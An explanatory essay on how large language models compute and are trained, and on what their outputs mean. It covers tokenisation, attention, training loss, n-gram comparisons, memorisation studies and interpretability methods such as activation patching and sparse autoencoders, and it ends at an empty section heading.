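# How Language Models Work, What They Do, and What Their Outputs Mean

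## Three questions about a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Large language models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units connected in layers. Their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by people. They answer questions, translate and write software, and they have revived an old dispute about machines and language. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to anything said to it, as Millière and Buckner recall in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Machines now appear to do this, and researchers disagree about what it implies.

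Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) borrows this exchange from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. The first question is how the computer produced that string, and the answer will describe numbers and operations on them. The second is what ability the string shows. The program may be able to name the capital of any country, however oddly the user phrases the question, or it may only have reproduced a sentence that is common on the web. The third is whether the string means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If it does, then it is true, and "Seville is the capital of Spain" would have been false.

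The question about meaning concerns the sentence on the screen, and people easily confuse it with two questions about the model. The first is whether the model understands the sentence. A tourist who reads a line from a phrasebook may understand none of it, but the waiter still brings the bill, because the sentence has its meaning in the language whether or not the tourist understands it. The second is whether the model itself means something by the sentence. The philosopher Paul Grice made this notion, speaker meaning, central in 1957. On his account, speakers mean something by an utterance when they intend it to affect a hearer's state of mind and intend the hearer to recognise that intention. Speaker meaning and sentence meaning usually agree, but they can differ. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who wants to remind a child about a school test but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm"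 to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the message, though the doctor intended no such thing.

So one can coherently hold that Claude's sentence is true even though Claude neither understands it nor means anything by it. Many philosophers reject this view because they think an utterance gets its meaning from the intentions of whoever produced it. Stone and Stojnić leave open what Claude means, and call meaning a "low bar" that a sentence can meet even if no mind produced it.

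### From question to answer

The developer's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, before the user's question. It then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are one token each, but other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of values that represents the token when it enters the network.

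The embeddings then pass through a transformer, a network design from 2017 that most current language models use. It is a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, and each block processes the output of the one below. Within a block, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then a feedforward step transforms the vector (a list of numbers) at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already there, so the vector at each position is a running total.

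Attention is at heart a weighted sum. For each position i, the network multiplies the current vectors by learned matrices to obtain a query for position i, and a key and a value for every position j up to and including i. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, divides the result by the square root of the vectors' length to keep it within bounds, and converts these scores into proportions α that sum to one. The output, before a last matrix restores it to the right size, is

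aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ  (summing over all j ≤ i)

where vⱼ is the value at position j. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". When the computation reaches "it", both "chicken" and "road" are plausible referents, and both get large proportions in the sum. The word "tired" would decide for the chicken, but it lies to the right and contributes nothing. A block runs several attention heads side by side, eight in the original transformer, each with its own matrices, so that one can specialise in pronouns and another in the agreement of subject and verb.

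After its last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. Developers can make the draw more predictable by dividing the scores by a number below one, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature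 of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

Because the output is sampled, the question about Spain may yield "Madrid", "The capital of Spain is Madrid", or occasionally a wrong answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with one sample from it. This matters for the question of ability because a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence of what the model can do.

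This process uses two kinds of numbers. Weights are the entries in all those matrices, and they stay the same once training ends. Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, is named for its 405 billion trained numbers. Activations are the values that the network computes while it processes a particular text. An instruction or a worked example in the prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so whatever a model picks up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product around the model stores a copy. The information that Madrid is the capital of Spain must come either from the weights or from the text the model is processing, which may include a web page that the surrounding software has fetched.

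### What training optimises

Training sets the weights. In its first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and at each position compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The measure of error, or loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)  (summing over t = 1 to T)

L is the average, over all T predictions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower L, and the cycle repeats. The calculation below for the Madrid sentence uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

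| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Madrid is | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Madrid is the | capital | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Madrid is the capital | of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Madrid is the capital of | Spain | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 0.80. If training raises the probability of "capital" to 0.50, the average falls to 0.66. Engineers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. In the table it is 2.2, as if the model were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. The same formula can score an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences. The formula does not measure whether the text is true, so a web page that placed the capital in Seville would push the weights towards Seville. Madrid gets the higher probability only because most of the pages have it right.

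BERT and its relatives are trained on masked-word prediction instead. The training procedure hides a token, and the model predicts it from the text on both sides. To fill the gap in "Madrid is the ___ of Spain", the model can use "of Spain", which a next-token model at the same point cannot. But it does not generate text from left to right, and engineers use it mainly to classify texts, for example by sentiment.

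Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly and follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin report that an early GPT model, told to translate "The small dog" into French, produced "The small dog crossed the road." Asked about the capital of Spain, a base model might well continue with a second quiz question. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant:

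- Instruction tuning applies the next-token loss to examples of instructions with suitable responses, and counts only the tokens of the response.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and makes the better one more probable. Better need not mean true: in one such dataset the preferred reply to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false.
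- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics, and shifts the weights towards whatever led to correct answers.

How much of the finished assistant is due to prediction? In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) says that most of it is, because the many other techniques of modern AI mainly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and still uses the loss to measure progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. Lin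 instead emphasises that post-training changes the weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so the assistant does not contain an unchanged predictor. Both can be right, because an ability may originate in pretraining even though the system that answers the user is no longer tuned for prediction alone.

### Marr's three levels

The loss, the attention step and the matrices are relevant to different questions about a language model. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed separating such questions into three levels, and he used a cash register as one of his examples. The computational level concerns what problem the register solves and what counts as solving it. The register adds prices, and the total must be the same whatever order the cashier enters them in, because the order doesn't matter in addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents prices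 and what steps it uses to add them. It might use decimal digits with carrying, for example, or binary. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out those steps, such as cogs in an old register or transistors in a new one. The levels are partly independent, since two registers can add by the same method using entirely different parts.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It places the training objective at the computational level, the learned representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, and the network's units, weights and circuits at the implementation level. Developers know the objective exactly because they chose it, but the network learns its algorithm during training, so researchers have to infer it. They do this by studying patterns of error, using probes (simple classifiers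 that detect a property in the activations), and isolating circuits (the parts of the network that cause a given behaviour).

Knowing only that a model is trained to predict text, we can expect it to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. In tests that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

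How the model produced the Madrid string is thus a question for the algorithmic and implementation levels. What ability the string shows is mostly a question for the computational level, which concerns the function that a system computes from inputs to outputs. But pretraining optimised the model to continue text, whereas the user wants it to name the capital, and in the letter-counting test the pretraining objective visibly interferes with the user's task. The objective is therefore a guide to a model's abilities, but only testing can establish them.

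Meaning is harder to place. Two cash registers of the same make, one in Madrid and one in New York, might both display 12.50. They solve the same problem by the same steps on the same chips, yet one figure stands for euros and the other for dollars. An engineer who knew everything about the machines at all three levels could not tell which currency each figure stood for, because that depends on the shops. The word "Madrid" may be similar. There is also a Madrid in New Mexico, and on the theories of reference that Millière and Buckner trace to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name stands for a particular place because somebody gave that place the name and later speakers took it over from earlier ones in an unbroken chain. If that is right, whether Claude's "Madrid" refers to the Spanish city depends on where the training text came from and how people used the word in it, and even a complete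 list of the weights would not include those facts.

A rival family of theories holds that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences. On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means what it does partly because one can infer from it that Spain has a capital. The model's inner organisation then bears directly on the question of meaning, and the algorithmic level is relevant again. Philosophers are therefore arguing partly about whether Marr's levels cover meaning.

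### Whether mechanism can settle meaning

Most people in the debate accept the account of tokens, loss and sampling given above, but they disagree about what follows from it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, known for a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages, argue that a language model cannot learn meaning because training on text alone never connects words to the world. Their opponents accept the description of the training but reject the conclusion.

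Stone and Stojnić explain what an inference of this kind needs. The automatic signs at a railway station also generate sentences, and these have meaning because engineers decided in advance which words should report which state of the trains. No engineer decided that Claude should output the sentence about Madrid, so if that sentence has a meaning, it must get it some other way. The tradition that descends from Grice looks to the speaker's intentions. This leads to three statements that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language; language is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, that is, aims of getting a hearer to recognise a particular message; and chatbots, given how they work, have no such intentions. Bender and other sceptics deny that the language is meaningful, Cappelen and Dever credit chatbots with intentions, and Stone and Stojnić reject the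 requirement that the producer have them.

The claim that chatbots lack intentions draws on facts about mechanism, though it also presupposes some view of what an intention is. The claim that meaning requires intentions is about language in general, and no measurement of activations could confirm it. A fact about weights or training therefore bears on meaning only when combined with a principle about what meaning requires, and people usually disagree about the principle. The same is true of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having a suitable internal model of a subject has every reason to inspect the network, but the inspection is largely irrelevant to someone who thinks understanding requires a body or conscious experience. Millière and Buckner attribute the polarisation of the whole debate to such background assumptions, which people often leave unstated and which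 determine what they count as evidence.

Even after we adopt a principle for what counts as understanding, we need to study the mechanism to tell whether a model meets it. If understanding the question about Spain requires an internal state that represents which city is the capital of which country, experiments can look for that state and may fail to find it. The output alone cannot show whether the state exists, because the model could produce "Madrid" from such a state or only because "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" often occur together in text.

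## What word statistics explain: n-grams and masked words

The simplest program that could answer "Madrid" is an n-gram model, which counts sequences of n tokens, called n-grams, in a text. It uses these counts to predict each token from the n−1 tokens before it and ignores everything earlier. Engineers built language models this way for decades before they switched to neural networks. On one sceptical view, today's models still do the same thing on a far larger scale. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe and reject this view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On this view, the model has tallied how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a", but has no grasp of the facts behind the tally. Researchers can test much of this by counting the n-grams in a model's training text and comparing the predictions from those counts with the model's own.

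### Counting by hand

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next token as a ratio of counts:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) = count(wₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … wₜ) / count(wₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The numerator counts how often the whole n-gram occurs in the training text, and the denominator counts how often its first n−1 tokens occur. Suppose the training text consists of three sentences:

- Madrid is the capital of Spain
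- Paris is the capital of France
- Madrid is the largest city in Spain

A bigram model (n = 2) predicts each word from the one before it. "The" occurs three times, twice before "capital" and once before "largest", so "capital" gets a probability of 2/3 and "largest" 1/3. "Of" precedes "Spain" once and "France" once, so each gets 1/2. Every other word has only one continuation. Starting from "Paris", the model can generate three sentences, each with probability 1/3: "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is the capital of Spain" and "Paris is the largest city in Spain". All three are grammatical, but the two that mention Spain are new and false.

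The model can connect Paris with France only if "Paris" is among the words it uses to predict the last one, which requires n = 6. The 6-gram model gives "France" a probability of 1 after "Paris is the capital of". But it can't calculate a probability for any word after "Lisbon is the capital of", because that sequence never occurs in the training text and the formula divides zero by zero.

More text does not solve this problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token sequences. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) cites a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A text of that length contains at most one in 20 billion of the possible sequences. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are ordinary phrases that nobody happened to write.

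Engineers have two standard remedies, smoothing and backing off. Smoothing takes some probability from continuations that occurred and gives it to those that did not. The crudest version adds one to every count. The small corpus has eleven distinct words, and the end of a sentence is a twelfth possible continuation. The probability of "capital" after "the" therefore falls from 0.67 to (2 + 1)/(3 + 12) = 0.20, and each of the ten continuations never seen there gets 0.07. Backing off means dropping the earliest word of the context, repeatedly if necessary, until the remaining words occur in the training text. *Infini-gram* (2024) applies this method to a trillion tokens of text, with no upper bound on n.

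For Lisbon, the model backs off to "is the capital of" and gives Spain and France equal odds, because it has dropped the only word that identifies the country. A table of counts can't represent Lisbon's similarity to Madrid and Paris, but a neural network can give similar words similar embeddings and treat them alike.

### How closely counts match a transformer

An ordinary n-gram model uses an unbroken run of the latest tokens. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how much of a transformer's output more flexible counting rules could describe. Each rule keeps, ignores or marginalises each token of the context. Marginalising a token means letting any token stand in its place. Take the context "the tired dog". A rule that keeps every token uses whatever followed "the tired dog" in the training text. If the rule ignores "tired", it uses whatever followed "the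 dog". If it marginalises "tired", it pools the continuations of "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and so on. With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred such rules.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. For each token in text held back from training, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer ranked the same token first.

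| Rules allowed, with up to seven tokens of context | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Backing off, one fixed procedure | 57% | 44% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 66% | 53% |
| Best rule that keeps or ignores tokens | 71% | 58% |
| Best rule of any kind | 78% | 65% |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the figures in the last row rise to 79% on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia, which are Nguyen's headline results. They are high, considering that the transformers themselves correctly predict the actual next token only 70% and 55% of the time.

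But Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with many rules to choose from, the closest one will always look accurate. Backing off fixes the rule in advance, so it is a fairer test of an n-gram model that has to work by itself. It agrees with the transformer on only about half of the tokens. Nguyen calls the results descriptive rather than explanatory, since nothing in them predicts which rule will fit. Even when a rule and the transformer agree on the top token, they can assign different probabilities to the other tokens. To turn the best rule's probabilities into the transformer's, one would have to move 27% of the total probability on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia.

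The rules describe some predictions better than others. Nguyen trained five copies of the TinyStories transformer on the same data in different orders. Where the copies made similar predictions, some rule usually described those predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training text. Early in training, the transformer's predictions move closer to the rules in general. Later, they move away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but keep moving closer to rules that use six or seven. The study does not cover what a model learns from its prompt, and Nguyen accepts that answering a request for a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics takes more than associations between particular tokens.

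Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. They tried to predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word from three numbers: the word's overall frequency, its probability under a 5-gram model, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At one point early in training, these three numbers account for 86% to 98% of the variation from word to word. They account for less after that, especially in the largest models, but still for at least half. During the same period, the larger models begin to outscore the smaller ones on standard tests. So the behaviour that these simple statistics don't explain is probably much of what makes the larger models useful.

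Any competent predictor of English gives "of" a high probability after "the capital" and gives rare words a low one almost everywhere, so its predictions will agree with simple word statistics to a good extent however it works. Explaining half the variation in a model's predictions therefore does not explain half of what the model can do. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in small models of two designs other than the transformer, which suggests that the phases come from the task of predicting text and not from attention. All of these are base models, and small by current standards, so the percentages do not apply to today's assistants. Even late in training, the models still give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram counts warrant, a bias much like the one in GPT-4's letter counting.

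### Masked words and shuffled sentences

N-gram statistics describe local word order. A masked-word model, by contrast, might do well mainly by learning which words occur together, in any order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They shuffled the words in every sentence of a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles so that no word kept its place, and trained the network from scratch to fill in masked words in the shuffled text. Then they trained it further on normal sentences for each of several standard tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

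The shuffled model scored only 3.3 percentage points lower on average than one trained on normal text. It did fairly well even on PAWS, scoring 89.7% against the normal model's 94.5%. PAWS tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and because the sentences share nearly all their words, the answer is supposed to depend on word order. When the shuffling moved blocks of four words instead of single words, the average loss was only 1.3 points. A model trained on words drawn at random by frequency, instead of taken from real sentences, lost 18 points. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from statistics about which words occur together. They suggested that the tests may be too easy, or that language understanding, in people too, may depend less on word order than linguists have assumed.

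The same network, trained on normal sentences but without information about each word's position, scored only 57.2% on PAWS, far below the shuffled model. This was puzzling because, if shuffling had destroyed word order, information about position should have been useless to the shuffled model.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had left some information about word order in the text. It moved whole words before the software split them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in order, and the network could learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Sentence length gave a weaker clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. To check that the information had survived,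 they trained a probe on the network's activations to predict which of two words had come first in a normal sentence. It was right about 80% of the time with the ordinary model, 65% to 72% with the shuffled one, and hardly more than half the time with the model that lacked position information.

They also found harder tests. In one, the model must work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names are equally likely to appear near "theory" and "convince", so only the order of the words shows who did the explaining. On a group of tests like this, the shuffled model scored 8.1 points lower on average than the ordinary one, and further training on normal sentences did not close the gap. The original 3.3 points therefore understate what order contributes, both because some order survived the shuffling and because the tests seldom needed it. But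 researchers had been using those ordinary tests to show that BERT understood language, and a model can do well on them mostly by knowing which words tend to appear together.

### N-gram machinery inside the network

Looking inside a transformer shows that it contains some parts that work like an n-gram table, which comparing outputs cannot show. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined the neurons, the individual units of the feedforward steps, in the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion weights. In the first half of the network, it found neurons that detect particular tokens. Such a neuron becomes active when the current token is one of a handful, usually variants of the same word, and stays inactive otherwise, regardless of what came before. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. There are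 similar detectors for pairs and triples of tokens.

When a detector for "weather" activates, it raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", much as a row of a bigram table would, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the score of the token that activates them, which helps turn a vector that represents the current token into one that represents the next.

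Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models, for a small set of weights that could reproduce bigram predictions with nearly all the others set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, 0.17% of them (not counting the embeddings) were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram predictions, while the full model's correlation was 0.63. Most of the selected weights are in feedforward steps, especially the one in the first block. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since this kind of search can find a moderately bigram-like subset even in an untrained network. Removing the selected weights gives stronger evidence, because the model then only repeats one frequent token, whereas removing an equally small random subset makes almost no difference. The rest of the network thus depends on this small bigram part,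 even though the full model's predictions differ considerably from bigram predictions.

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives each string exactly the same probability as the n-gram model does. In one construction for n = 4, three attention heads each pick out a different one of the three preceding tokens, and the rest of the network converts the combination into the right probabilities. The proof assumes a form of attention that can give a token zero weight, which the standard softmax cannot do, as *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes. The proof sets a lower limit on what transformers can express, but it does not show that training produces such a network or that a trained network does nothing more.

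### Could the table fit?

In one sense, every language model with a limited context is an n-gram model. If a model reads at most 100,000 tokens, a table with n = 100,001 would reproduce its predictions perfectly. The table would need one row for each possible context, and the number of rows would have about 470,000 digits. In this sense the claim is true, but it concerns only which function the model computes (Marr's computational level), and quite different procedures can compute the same function. The claim is interesting only if it means that the network stores the sequences in its training text and looks them up.

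A language model does not have enough room to store all its training text verbatim. Morris and colleagues measured how much a transformer can memorise by training small ones on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, so any success must come from storage. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text could store about one bit for every 520 tokens. The rate comes from models with fewer than 7 million weights and depends on the experiment, but other experiments have found lower rates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 bits per weight in a related experiment with random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies in which models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times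 and 1 bit after 100 times.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual examples until they reach capacity. If the training text exceeds that capacity, the models shift from memorising examples to learning patterns that apply across many texts. This is also why the researchers do not treat a correct output as proof of memorisation. A model that has learned to add can complete a sum that appears nowhere in its training text, whereas a table of counts would have to back off to some other sum.

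A model that copies little on average can still copy a lot from particular texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that various models assign to the exact next 50 tokens of a book, given the 50 before. Memorisation varied enormously between books and between models. Meta's 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. So when a model recites a famous passage, the sceptic's description may be roughly right about that output. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that memorised fragments, n-gram statistics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task.

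Engineers have since come close to testing this directly by building an n-gram table into a large model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, started from a common design in which the network uses only a few groups of its weights for each token and leaves most idle. They moved some of the idle weights into a table called Engram. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the network looks up a vector from those rows, scales it by how well it suits the context, and adds it to its running total. With the total size kept at 27 billion weights and computation per token unchanged, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 57.4 to 60.4. The score on a set of hard reasoning problems rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9. Other developers have adopted similar tables, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among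 the models that have one.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a lookup table helps with reasoning because an ordinary transformer has to assemble familiar phrases by computation. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" stands for the country in the first two layers, for a royal title by the fourth, and for Diana only at the sixth. A table that supplies such phrases frees the early layers for other work, and the activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the model without the table. That gain would be hard to explain if the transformer were already a large n-gram table. The table cannot replace the rest of the network, however. In smaller test models, prediction was best when the table held 20% to 25% of the idle weights, and the advantage over a model with no table had disappeared when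 it held about 60%.

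## Finding mechanisms in weights and activations

A network that correctly completes sums that were not in its training text must have learned a procedure for adding. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such procedures in a network's weights and activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", which is a procedure that gives the same outputs as the network, and a "where", which pairs each quantity in the procedure with particular activations.

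The procedure and the mapping have to fit together at every step. Suppose someone claims that a cash register adds in binary, with a high voltage on a wire standing for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An engineer can read two prices off the wires and add them in binary on paper, or let the register add them and then read the wires. If the claim is right, both methods give the same digits, including the carries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the intermediate steps of the explanation match those of the system. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. If the register works in decimal, a binary account that gives the right totals has only behavioural faithfulness.

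A complete list of the arithmetic that produced an output is a true explanation of that output. For a model with 405 billion weights, the list for one token has roughly 810 billion multiplications and additions. Each number follows from earlier ones, so the list fully explains why "Spain" got the highest score after "Madrid is the capital of". But "Lisbon is the capital of" would need a new list, and nothing in the two lists would show what the two runs have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but still has no explanation of the larger system.

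On one view, an explanation gives understanding when it compresses the observations into something much shorter, from which a person can recover them and predict new ones. Being short is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The search for mechanisms therefore assumes that people can understand the procedures in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture. If it fails for some ability, the list of operations may be the best explanation of that ability anyone can give.

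### From probes to patches

The standard methods differ in how much they can prove, and probing proves the least. A probe for verb tense, for example, takes a layer's activations and returns "past" or "present". High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about tense in an accessible form, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many such findings from 2016 to 2019 and urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

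Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher replaces the part's activations with zeros or with their average and runs the network again. If the network can no longer put verbs in the right tense, the part was necessary for that task under the conditions of the test. Chang and Bergen performed an ablation when they removed the bigram weights in their experiment. Ablation is imprecise, because removing a part that every task depends on will also ruin verb tense, and a network with two redundant parts can lose either one without any visible effect.

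Activation patching is more precise because it replaces one meaningful value with another. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "Madrid is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", then reruns it on the Madrid text while copying in the activations from one place in the Paris run. If the output switches from "Spain" to "France", the activations at that place carry the information that determines which country the network names. Researchers used similar edits to test whether Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, keeps track of the board.

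Patching can also test a whole procedure. Suppose we hypothesize that a network computes a + b + d by first computing a + b and storing it in a certain group of activations. If so, copying that group from a run on 2 + 3 + 1 into a run on 4 + 4 + 1 should change the answer from 9 to 6. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score is strong evidence that the chosen activations can play their hypothesized role. However, Méloux and colleagues recount a worry from an earlier debate that a swap may activate a dormant pathway, which the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

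All of these methods require the researcher to have something in mind to look for, but a sparse autoencoder produces candidate features without labels.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Single neurons are usually poor candidates because one neuron responds to many unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents properties as directions in the space of activations, and it packs in more directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular to one another. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation vector x as

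x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ  (summing over all features i)

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions of length one, and each fᵢ is a strength that is zero or positive. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rewritten vector. The first term penalises errors in the rewriting and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Activations from a large body of text go in. Out comes a dictionary of directions, the features, with the strength of each one on every token. Nothing labels them: a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strong and propose a name for it.

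In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic applied this method to activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest of their three autoencoders had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

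One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It passes a sensitivity test because it activates when the bridge is mentioned in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese or Russian. It also responds to a photograph of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

A feature for bridges in general would also respond to all of these, so for the name to fit, the feature should also be specific, meaning that it is active only when the text is about this bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched its proposed description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Almost all the strong activations were on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that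 most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Both observations can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. The name would then fit the strong activations, but a monitor that treated any activation as a mention of the bridge would usually be wrong.

The third test is steering, in which the researcher fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value while the model generates text and looks at what changes. With this feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Normally it would have said that it had no physical form. In its summary of the research, Anthropic concluded from such results that features shape the model's behaviour and don't just accompany it. The results do show that pushing the activations in this direction is enough to make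 the model talk about the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far above any value the feature reaches in normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the feature's role when the model answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check how faithfully it captures the model's computation. Anthropic estimated that finding all the features with this method would take far more computing power than it took to train Claude. A list of features also doesn't show how the model combines them, so researchers would still have to find the circuits. Barez and colleagues discuss other problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicated features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

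### Reading words that a model has not produced

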